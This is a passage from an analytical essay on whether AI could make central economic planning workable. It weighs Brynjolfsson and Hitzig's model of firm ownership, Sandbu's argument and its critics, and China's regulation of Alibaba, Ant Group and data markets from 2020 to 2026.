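Suppose a little extra effort by a manager adds $60 of value if the manager works with headquarters and $12 if the manager works alone. Under the model's bargaining rule, the manager gets a sixth of the first amount and half of the second. The manager also gets a share of what headquarters and both managers could produce together, but that share is the same whoever owns the ovens. Leaving that share aside, a manager who owns the oven earns $10 + $6 = $16 from the extra effort. If headquarters owns both ovens, the manager can produce nothing alone and earns only $10. Headquarters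 gains nothing from the second oven in this bargain, because that oven is useless without what the other manager knows. So the managers should own the ovens, much as Hayek would have recommended.

If AI lets headquarters own the knowledge as well, headquarters can run the two cafés together, which multiplies the $60 by some number, λ. The manager's reward becomes $10 × λ, which is more than $16 if λ is above 1.6. Headquarters also has more reason to invest when it owns everything, so central ownership is then better on both counts. In general, the condition is λ > 1 + 3α, where α is the share of the value that a manager can produce alone (here 12/60, or 0.2).

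AI has a second effect in the model because headquarters can keep track of only a limited number of cafés. With 100 cafés and the same α, λ must exceed about 2.4 if headquarters can handle 50 of them, but only about 1.2 if it can handle all 100.

The evidence so far fits Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's argument. The four largest American retailers had less than 15% of the market in the 1970s and have more than 40% today, and other research finds that companies that spend heavily on information technology tend to grow larger. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that these trends may not predict what more powerful AI will do. They also expect some decisions to stay local, for instance where data are scarce or a signal would take too long to arrive, but think these will probably become a smaller share of the economy as AI improves.

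However, this is a model of companies. The $60 comes from customers who could have bought their coffee elsewhere, and the ovens have a price because other people want ovens. The model doesn't explain how headquarters would know what anything was worth if it owned every café, farm and oven factory in the country. It gives a good reason to expect bigger and more centralised companies, but a much weaker reason to expect governments to plan economies.

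Managers may also prefer to keep their best techniques off camera if they see that recording them will pass their skill to headquarters and weaken their own bargaining position. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig raise a related worry, that people will have less reason to acquire skills at all.

### Sandbu and his critics

In August 2026 Martin Sandbu, the Financial Times's European economics commentator, extended the argument to the whole economy. INDEP, a network that supports democratic planning, published an extract in *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026). Sandbu thinks that if AI delivers even part of what people promise, it could make possible a socialist planned economy that was "never remotely realistic — until now". He writes that an AI with access to data from every transaction our devices record "would surely bury Hayek". He thinks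 it might even do without prices, by predicting who wants what and who can make it at what cost.

The finance professor Craig Pirrong replied in *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*, a post on his blog Streetwise Professor. His best point is that if AI allocates resources, the transactions it was supposed to learn from will never happen. This is the same paradox Zhang described, and a more capable AI does not resolve it, though the paradox is still much weaker if people can shop freely.

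Pirrong also argues that AI's information is out of date because it relies only on the data it was trained on, while machines break, workers find better ways to use them, and people change their minds about how much they want to work. This argument was stronger when models could not look anything up. An AI connected to a factory's sensors could detect a broken machine before the owner notices.

He is more convincing when he says that much of this information is private. Employees know things their employers don't, and companies use accounting systems and pay schemes to draw it out of them. A worker who finds a shortcut will keep quiet about it if they expect that reporting it will raise their quota. More computing power doesn't change that, although more surveillance might.

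Pirrong's example of electricity comes close to what Lange wanted. In much of the United States, a central operator collects offers from power producers and bids from buyers, and an algorithm decides which power stations run, sometimes in intervals of five minutes. A computer can therefore do the allocating very well. But it relies on owners who pay for their own fuel and lose money if they misjudge their offers, so the operator can solve the equations without having to find out the coefficients itself.

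The Cosmos Institute, which promotes a philosophical approach to building AI, answered Brynjolfsson and Hitzig in *AI won't fix central planning*, published before Sandbu's column. The piece describes a bank manager who senses that something is wrong when a business owner asks for more time to repay a loan. A model could learn from recordings of such meetings, but somebody would first have to use judgement to choose what to record. I would not give this argument much weight, because objections based on what AI cannot yet perceive have a poor record and get weaker as AI improves. The institute concedes that the philosopher Michael Polanyi once used driving as an example of a skill that nobody could learn from theory, and that cars now drive themselves.

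The institute's other example holds up better. Sony's research found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record, but its co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman anyway in 1979. People wanted it only once it existed. The pension investor APG makes the same point about the iPhone in *AI and the upside-down world* (2026). A very good AI might have guessed better than Sony's researchers, but someone would still have had to make the Walkman and see whether people bought it.

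APG grants that AI can run experiments for a planner too, but asks who would decide which ideas to fund and which failures to abandon. In a market, an inventor whom one investor turns down can go to another. The Soviet Union shows what can happen without that choice. As Carl Benedikt Frey writes for the IMF (2025), it built its own version of Silicon Valley at Zelenograd, near Moscow, and had no shortage of scientists. But officials in Moscow directed the work, while engineers in California moved between start-ups that were trying many things at once. A planner could copy this by giving independent teams their own budgets and letting them fail, but the more freedom the teams had, the less the system would resemble central planning.

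Boettke and colleagues add that companies will have AI too. They conclude that many companies with good computers will always use more knowledge than one planner with a good computer. "Always" is too strong, because Brynjolfsson and Hitzig show how a centre can gain from coordinating things that separate owners would not. But it's a mistake to compare a planner who has AI with a market that doesn't, as enthusiasts for planning often do.

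Saifedean Ammous (2026), an economist of the Austrian school, thinks the problem with planning is property rather than knowledge. However much information a computer has, he argues, it cannot calculate with capital that nobody owns, because nobody gains when a plan succeeds or loses when it fails. He says this is why Amazon can plan for hundreds of millions of people, while socialism failed in a country as small as Estonia.

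The kettle factory shows that this is partly wrong, because a computer can work out what steel is worth there without anybody owning it, as long as the figures are right. But Ammous gives good reasons why the figures might be wrong and why nobody might bother to correct them. Dapprich and Greenwood suggest that a planned economy could reward good managers and inventors with extra goods instead of shares. That might work for improvements that are easy to measure. It would be harder to reward someone for a bet like the Walkman, which looked foolish until it succeeded, and harder still to make an official bear the loss if such a bet failed.

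People can worry about a central AI without sharing the Austrian school's view of markets. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) writes that even if Hayek was right about decentralisation, AI "may have fundamentally changed the nature of the game". But in *Power and Progress*, published the same year, he and Simon Johnson argue that new technology tends to benefit whoever controls it unless other people have the power to push back. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also worry that companies could use their size to lobby governments and their AI systems to shape what people read. APG raises the question of how different central planning would be from a single AI company that controls much of production and works closely with the state. Better AI makes this worry more serious, because a system that planned badly would give its owners much less power.

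## What China's treatment of its platforms since 2020 shows

In 2017 some foreign journalists expected the Chinese government to learn far more about the economy by tapping the platforms' data. In the Wall Street Journal report that quoted Ma's prediction, Browne described a project that required Alibaba, Tencent and others to send consumer data to state "superhubs". Regulators would follow credit and investment in real time, and algorithms would use this information to steady markets and prevent speculative bubbles. Browne called this "digital Leninism", a term borrowed from the German political scientist Sebastian Heilmann.

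Most of this is economic management rather than planning. A central bank can monitor every loan and still let manufacturers decide how much to produce. Browne came closer to describing a planned economy when he wrote that technicians were preparing to use sensors to monitor machines such as robots and measure their performance against industrial goals. But he also wrote that the market set most prices, and he doubted that tech bosses would stay enthusiastic if officials on their boards started giving orders. Regulators were already pressing the biggest companies for a 1% stake and a say in decisions. Chandler (2017) wrote in *Big Data meets Big Brother* that the central bank had ordered mobile payment companies to connect to a central clearing house so that regulators could see their transactions.

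Chinese regulators had struggled to get hold of data. *China's Big Data Push Runs Into Orwell and Red Tape*, which Laskai wrote earlier that year for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes two setbacks. The securities regulator commissioned a system for catching insider trading in 2014, but its departments would not give up their own systems, and its chairman complained that they kept finding excuses for delay. The drug regulator had required drug traders to use a tracking system run by Alibaba, which would have helped to catch counterfeits. The regulator pulled out in February 2016 after the industry objected and critics pointed to a conflict of interest.

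The people who had the records did not want to hand them over. The records were ordinary data that a computer could store and send, so Hayek's knowledge problem does not explain these failures.

### A speech, a listing and a fine

By October 2020 Ma had retired as Alibaba's chairman, and Ant Group, the affiliate that runs the Alipay payment app, was about to list its shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong in what would have been the largest listing in history. On 24 October, the day after Ant priced its shares, Ma told a financial conference in Shanghai that Chinese banks had a "pawnshop mentality" because they relied on collateral. He wanted lenders to judge people by big data instead. He compared the Basel Accords, the international rules on bank capital, to a "seniors club", and said nobody should manage an airport like a railway station. Mowbray (2020), in *Social Media Applauds Jack Ma's Detailed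 Critique of China's Financial Sector*, reported that the hashtag "Jack Ma dares say it" trended for days.

In this speech, Ma described data as helping a lender decide which customers to trust. He said that "innovation mainly comes from the marketplace" and that the search for a digital currency should start from demand, not from the regulators' point of view. Zhang could have agreed with nearly all of that, which makes it even harder to read Ma as an advocate of central planning.

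On 2 November the central bank and three other financial regulators summoned Ma. They warned that Ant would face the same limits on capital and borrowing as banks, Fortune (2020) reported. The Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended the listing the next day, two days before trading was due to begin. Its *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020) cites the meeting and a change in financial technology regulation as reasons Ant might no longer qualify, and does not mention the speech.

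A capital rule limits how much a company can lend with a given amount of its own money. If Ant had to put up 10 yuan for every 100 yuan it lent, for example, it could lend 100 billion yuan with 10 billion of its own. That restricts the total, but Ant still chooses the borrowers. Ant held about 2.15 trillion yuan of consumer and small-business loans, according to The Financial Gazette (2024). The newspaper quotes the American economist Nicholas Lardy, who thought reducing financial risk was part of the motive. He said Xi Jinping's desire to cut down rival sources of power might be another part.

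The Vibes, a news site, quotes an analyst who believed that officials had planned the crackdown long before Ma spoke. Perhaps they had, but regulators who had long meant to treat Ant like a bank could have settled the rules before it priced its shares. The timing makes it hard to believe that the speech played no part, even if the rules were reasonable.

The case against Alibaba concerned its treatment of sellers. On 10 April 2021 China's competition authority, the State Administration for Market Regulation, fined it 18.228 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion), or 4% of its 2019 sales in China. The law allows between 1% and 10%, and the fine was three times the previous record (Caixin Global, 2021). According to Mondaq, the legal ground was Article 17 of the Anti-Monopoly Law, which forbids a dominant company from restricting whom its trading partners deal with unless it has a good reason.

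According to Xinhua's *China's top market regulator imposes penalty on Alibaba Group over monopoly conduct* (2021), Alibaba had forbidden merchants from opening shops or joining promotions on rival platforms since 2015. It enforced the ban by monitoring what sellers did elsewhere and making those who broke the rule harder to find in its search results, according to the legal scholar Alexandr Svetlicinii in Wolters Kluwer's *China's antitrust penalty for Alibaba*.

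The regulator ordered Alibaba to stop the practice but did not set prices or quantities. By Zhang's reasoning, the order should have made the data more informative, because a seller's presence on Taobao reveals little if the seller is not free to leave. The order was also nearly the opposite of Wang and Li's state-owned monopoly, since it left Alibaba privately owned and made it easier for others to compete.

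### Zhang's warning and what became of it

The campaign soon spread beyond monopolies. In July 2021 the government banned tutoring companies from making a profit, and it later limited the hours children could spend on video games. These measures affected output. Officials had decided that the country should have less of two things families were willing to pay for, which is closer to planning than anything they did to Alibaba. But they did not need big data to do this, and they were not trying to work out what people wanted.

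Xi was also promoting "common prosperity", a campaign to reduce inequality. Zhang responded around the start of September with an essay on the website of the Chinese Economists 50 Forum, a think tank. In Bloomberg's (2021) summary, Zhang argued that market reforms had made China fairer by giving ordinary people a way out of poverty. He said attacks on rich people and entrepreneurs would hurt jobs, consumers and charitable giving. If entrepreneurs lost the motivation to create wealth, he argued, the government would have nothing to redistribute, and ever more intervention would lead only to "common poverty".

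This is Zhang's argument about incentives, not the paradox about data. It depends on whether people who might start a company like Alibaba still think it worth the trouble.

The essay disappeared from Zhang's channel on WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, after what the notice called "complaints by users". Wang reported in *China risks 'common poverty' if Beijing excessively intervenes in market, economist warns* that the forum's copy was still up that Friday evening. On 9 September the Taipei Times (2021) reported that an article warning of "common poverty" by a liberal economist, whom it did not name, was no longer available online. The description fits Zhang, but it is unclear whether the forum's copy had also gone.

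Others shared Zhang's worry. The Taipei Times quotes Victor Gao, once Deng Xiaoping's interpreter, who feared that officials would overdo the campaign and harm innovation. Even the editor of the nationalistic Global Times publicly rebutted a blogger who had welcomed the crackdown as a "profound revolution". Vice Premier Liu He promised that support for private business would not change.

*The People's Republic of Data* (2026), a report by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, says that in the same period the government cancelled some official economic data series and banned unflattering private estimates. The commission advises the US Congress and regards China as a rival, but its account fits Xu Chenggang's warning that political fear stops people from passing on information. Suppressing unwelcome figures makes it harder for a government to plan with them, however good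 its computers are.

### A market for data, with the state watching

In April 2020, six months before Ma's speech, the Party and government listed data as a factor of production alongside land, labour, capital and technology. This was close to Ma's description of data as the means of production. But Chinese policy now treats factors of production largely as things to trade, and officials set out to create a market in data.

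The main rules are in the CCP Central Committee and State Council's *Constructing a Basic System for Data* (December 2022), which calls for market pricing of company data and "government-guided pricing" when businesses pay to use public data, the records that government offices produce. Companies may hold, use and earn money from the data they collect. Government agencies may obtain company data in the course of their duties, as the law allows, but must respect limits on its use.

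A new agency, the National Data Administration, took charge of the policy in October 2023. Xinhua's *China inaugurates national data administration* (2023) describes its job as building data infrastructure and coordinating the sharing and use of data. DigiChina's *Establishing the National Data Administration* (2023) shows that it belongs to the National Development and Reform Commission, the successor to the State Planning Commission. So far the agency has mostly tried to encourage trade rather than plan the economy with data.

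They have been slow to do so. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission reports that official exchanges handled or registered about 20% of data transactions in 2024, up from less than 5% in 2021. Government agencies and state-owned companies supplied most of the data sold on the Guiyang exchange as of 2023. The large private platforms, including Alibaba, are reluctant to give data to the state, much as Laskai's drug traders were reluctant to give data to Alibaba. They see their records as a competitive advantage and distrust the state-led exchanges, especially since the crackdown.

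Officials have also struggled to decide what data are worth. Since 2024 companies have been able to enter data on their balance sheets, initially at what they cost to produce. A bus company that spends 3 million yuan collecting passenger records can enter them at that amount, even if nobody would pay a tenth of it. Accountants treat many assets this way, so the rule isn't central price-setting. But problems arose when investors started to lend against these assets. Local governments' financing companies used securities backed by data to get around limits on their debt, and people in the industry said the data were unlikely to earn much. In June 2026 the authorities stopped approving new securities of this kind.

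I think this is the episode's best illustration of Mises's point about calculation. Everybody knew what the data had cost, but they could not tell from the cost what the data were worth to someone who could have spent the money on something else.

The state has bought the 1% stakes that Browne had heard about. People call them "golden shares" because a tiny holding can carry special rights, such as a seat on the board. A fund set up by China's internet regulator took 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary in Guangzhou. Inquirer's *China acquires 'golden shares' in two Alibaba units* dates this to December 2022, and the South China Morning Post's *China's government to take 'golden shares' in Alibaba, Tencent* to 4 January 2023.

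The reported aim was tighter control over content on Youku, Alibaba's video service, and UCWeb, its web browser. The stake is an ownership right, but controlling a video service's content also means controlling part of its output, since an official who can block a drama has some say over what Youku makes. That power does not evidently extend to how many kettles people sell on Taobao.

### Ma's return and the cases of 2026

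The pressure eased in 2023. In July the financial authorities fined Ant and its subsidiaries 7.123 billion yuan under banking and money-laundering laws. The Asia Business Daily's *Is China Ending Its Crackdown on Big Tech?* reports that some in the market took the fine as the end of the uncertainty. In December 2024 Ma made a rare appearance at Ant's twentieth anniversary, where, according to Fortune (2024), he talked about the opportunities AI would bring.

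On 17 February 2025 Ma was among the entrepreneurs who met Xi Jinping in Beijing. Other entrepreneurs learned from the invitation that Ma was back in favour, though it changed no rule about output, prices or ownership. The fact that they needed to know this is stronger support for Zhang's worry than any fine.

Enforcement has picked up again since then, and most of it concerns how platforms treat sellers and customers. In July 2026 the competition authority took 5.179 billion yuan from the travel company Trip.com, made up of a 3.521 billion yuan fine and the company's illegal gains. Xinhua's *Antitrust penalty on travel giant underscores China's push for healthier platform economy* (2026) explains that Trip.com had used its rules, its software and its control over what customers see to make certain hotels work with it exclusively and offer it the lowest price on the internet. The regulator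 objected that hotels had lost the freedom to set their own prices, so in this case the state was telling a private platform to stop acting as a central authority over prices.

Officials are less relaxed about prices they consider too low. In June, Beijing's market regulator summoned Taobao, JD.com, Pinduoduo and two other platforms as part of a campaign against "rat race" competition. Most of the faults reported in Global Times' *Major e-commerce platforms in China summoned by market regulator* (2026) concern honesty. Taobao, for example, advertised 10 billion yuan of subsidies without confirming that it had spent the money. But a regulator that wants to end a price war has a view about what prices should be, even though nobody fixed a price in this case. In September, The Straits Times' *China investigates Meituan and Alibaba units for suspected antitrust violations* (2026) reported new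 investigations into a unit of the delivery company Meituan and an Alibaba air-travel business.

The measure closest to old-fashioned planning concerned data centres. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission cites reports that in June 2026 three agencies, including the National Data Administration, restricted small data centres and required new ones to go into central hubs. Here the state did decide where capital goods should go, because local governments had built too many data centres without coordinating and many stood underused. Central planners were correcting local officials, so the episode is weak evidence that either group plans well.

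### Did planning return?

Few commentators connect these events with the dispute between Ma and Zhang. Browne linked Ma's prediction to the state's plans for data, but he wrote three years before the crackdown and did not mention Zhang. Later writers mostly argue about Chinese platforms in general, so their views bear on the dispute only indirectly.

The economist Bert Hofman comes closest to saying that the state's actions proved Zhang right. Hofman (2021) argued that China wanted to move its technology sector from the consumer internet to "hard tech", and that doing so might sap the entrepreneurial energy behind its success. That supports Zhang's theory of entrepreneurship. After regulators halted Ant's listing two days before it was due, founders also had to predict what regulators would do.

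But it does not test the paradox about data, because shoppers still chose what to buy and sellers still set prices, so the records kept their value. Companies that were never founded are also hard to count, and the pandemic and property slump in the same years make it difficult to isolate the effects of state control. The platforms' reluctance to share data is firmer evidence, and it suggests a more modest version of the paradox. The data still existed, but state control gave their owners another reason not to share them.

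Others think the state was moving towards the planning that Ma foresaw. The Financial Gazette attributes the pressure on private companies to a belief that a state-managed planned economy works better than a free market. Andrew Gilholm of the consultancy Control Risks, quoted in Democracy Digest's *China and Big Tech*, said more cautiously that Beijing could "use data instead of privatization to boost competition". On that account, data would let the government keep its state-owned companies and still get some of the benefits of a market.

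Gilholm's version fits the evidence better. The government has gained access to data, small stakes and an agency to coordinate them, much as Browne expected, but it has used them to supervise, censor and promote trade. In its orders to Alibaba, Ant and Trip.com, it never told them what to produce. If Ma foresaw this, it was as the "smarter" market he described in Guiyang.

Svetlicinii saw the Alibaba fine as recognisable competition law, though guided by industrial policy. Towson, another analyst in The Vibes, said most major governments had come to think big tech was too powerful. Similar rules exist elsewhere. In 2015, Germany's competition authority banned Booking.com's "best price" clauses, which resembled what Trip.com demanded of hotels.

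The Chinese state applied its rules in a less familiar way. Svetlicinii notes that Alibaba waived its right to comment, defend itself or ask for a hearing, so the decision came only four days after the formal objections. He thought an appeal highly unlikely. American and European technology companies usually fight large fines for years. Alibaba accepted its record penalty "with sincerity", and had probably concluded that even a successful challenge would harm it more than accepting the penalty.
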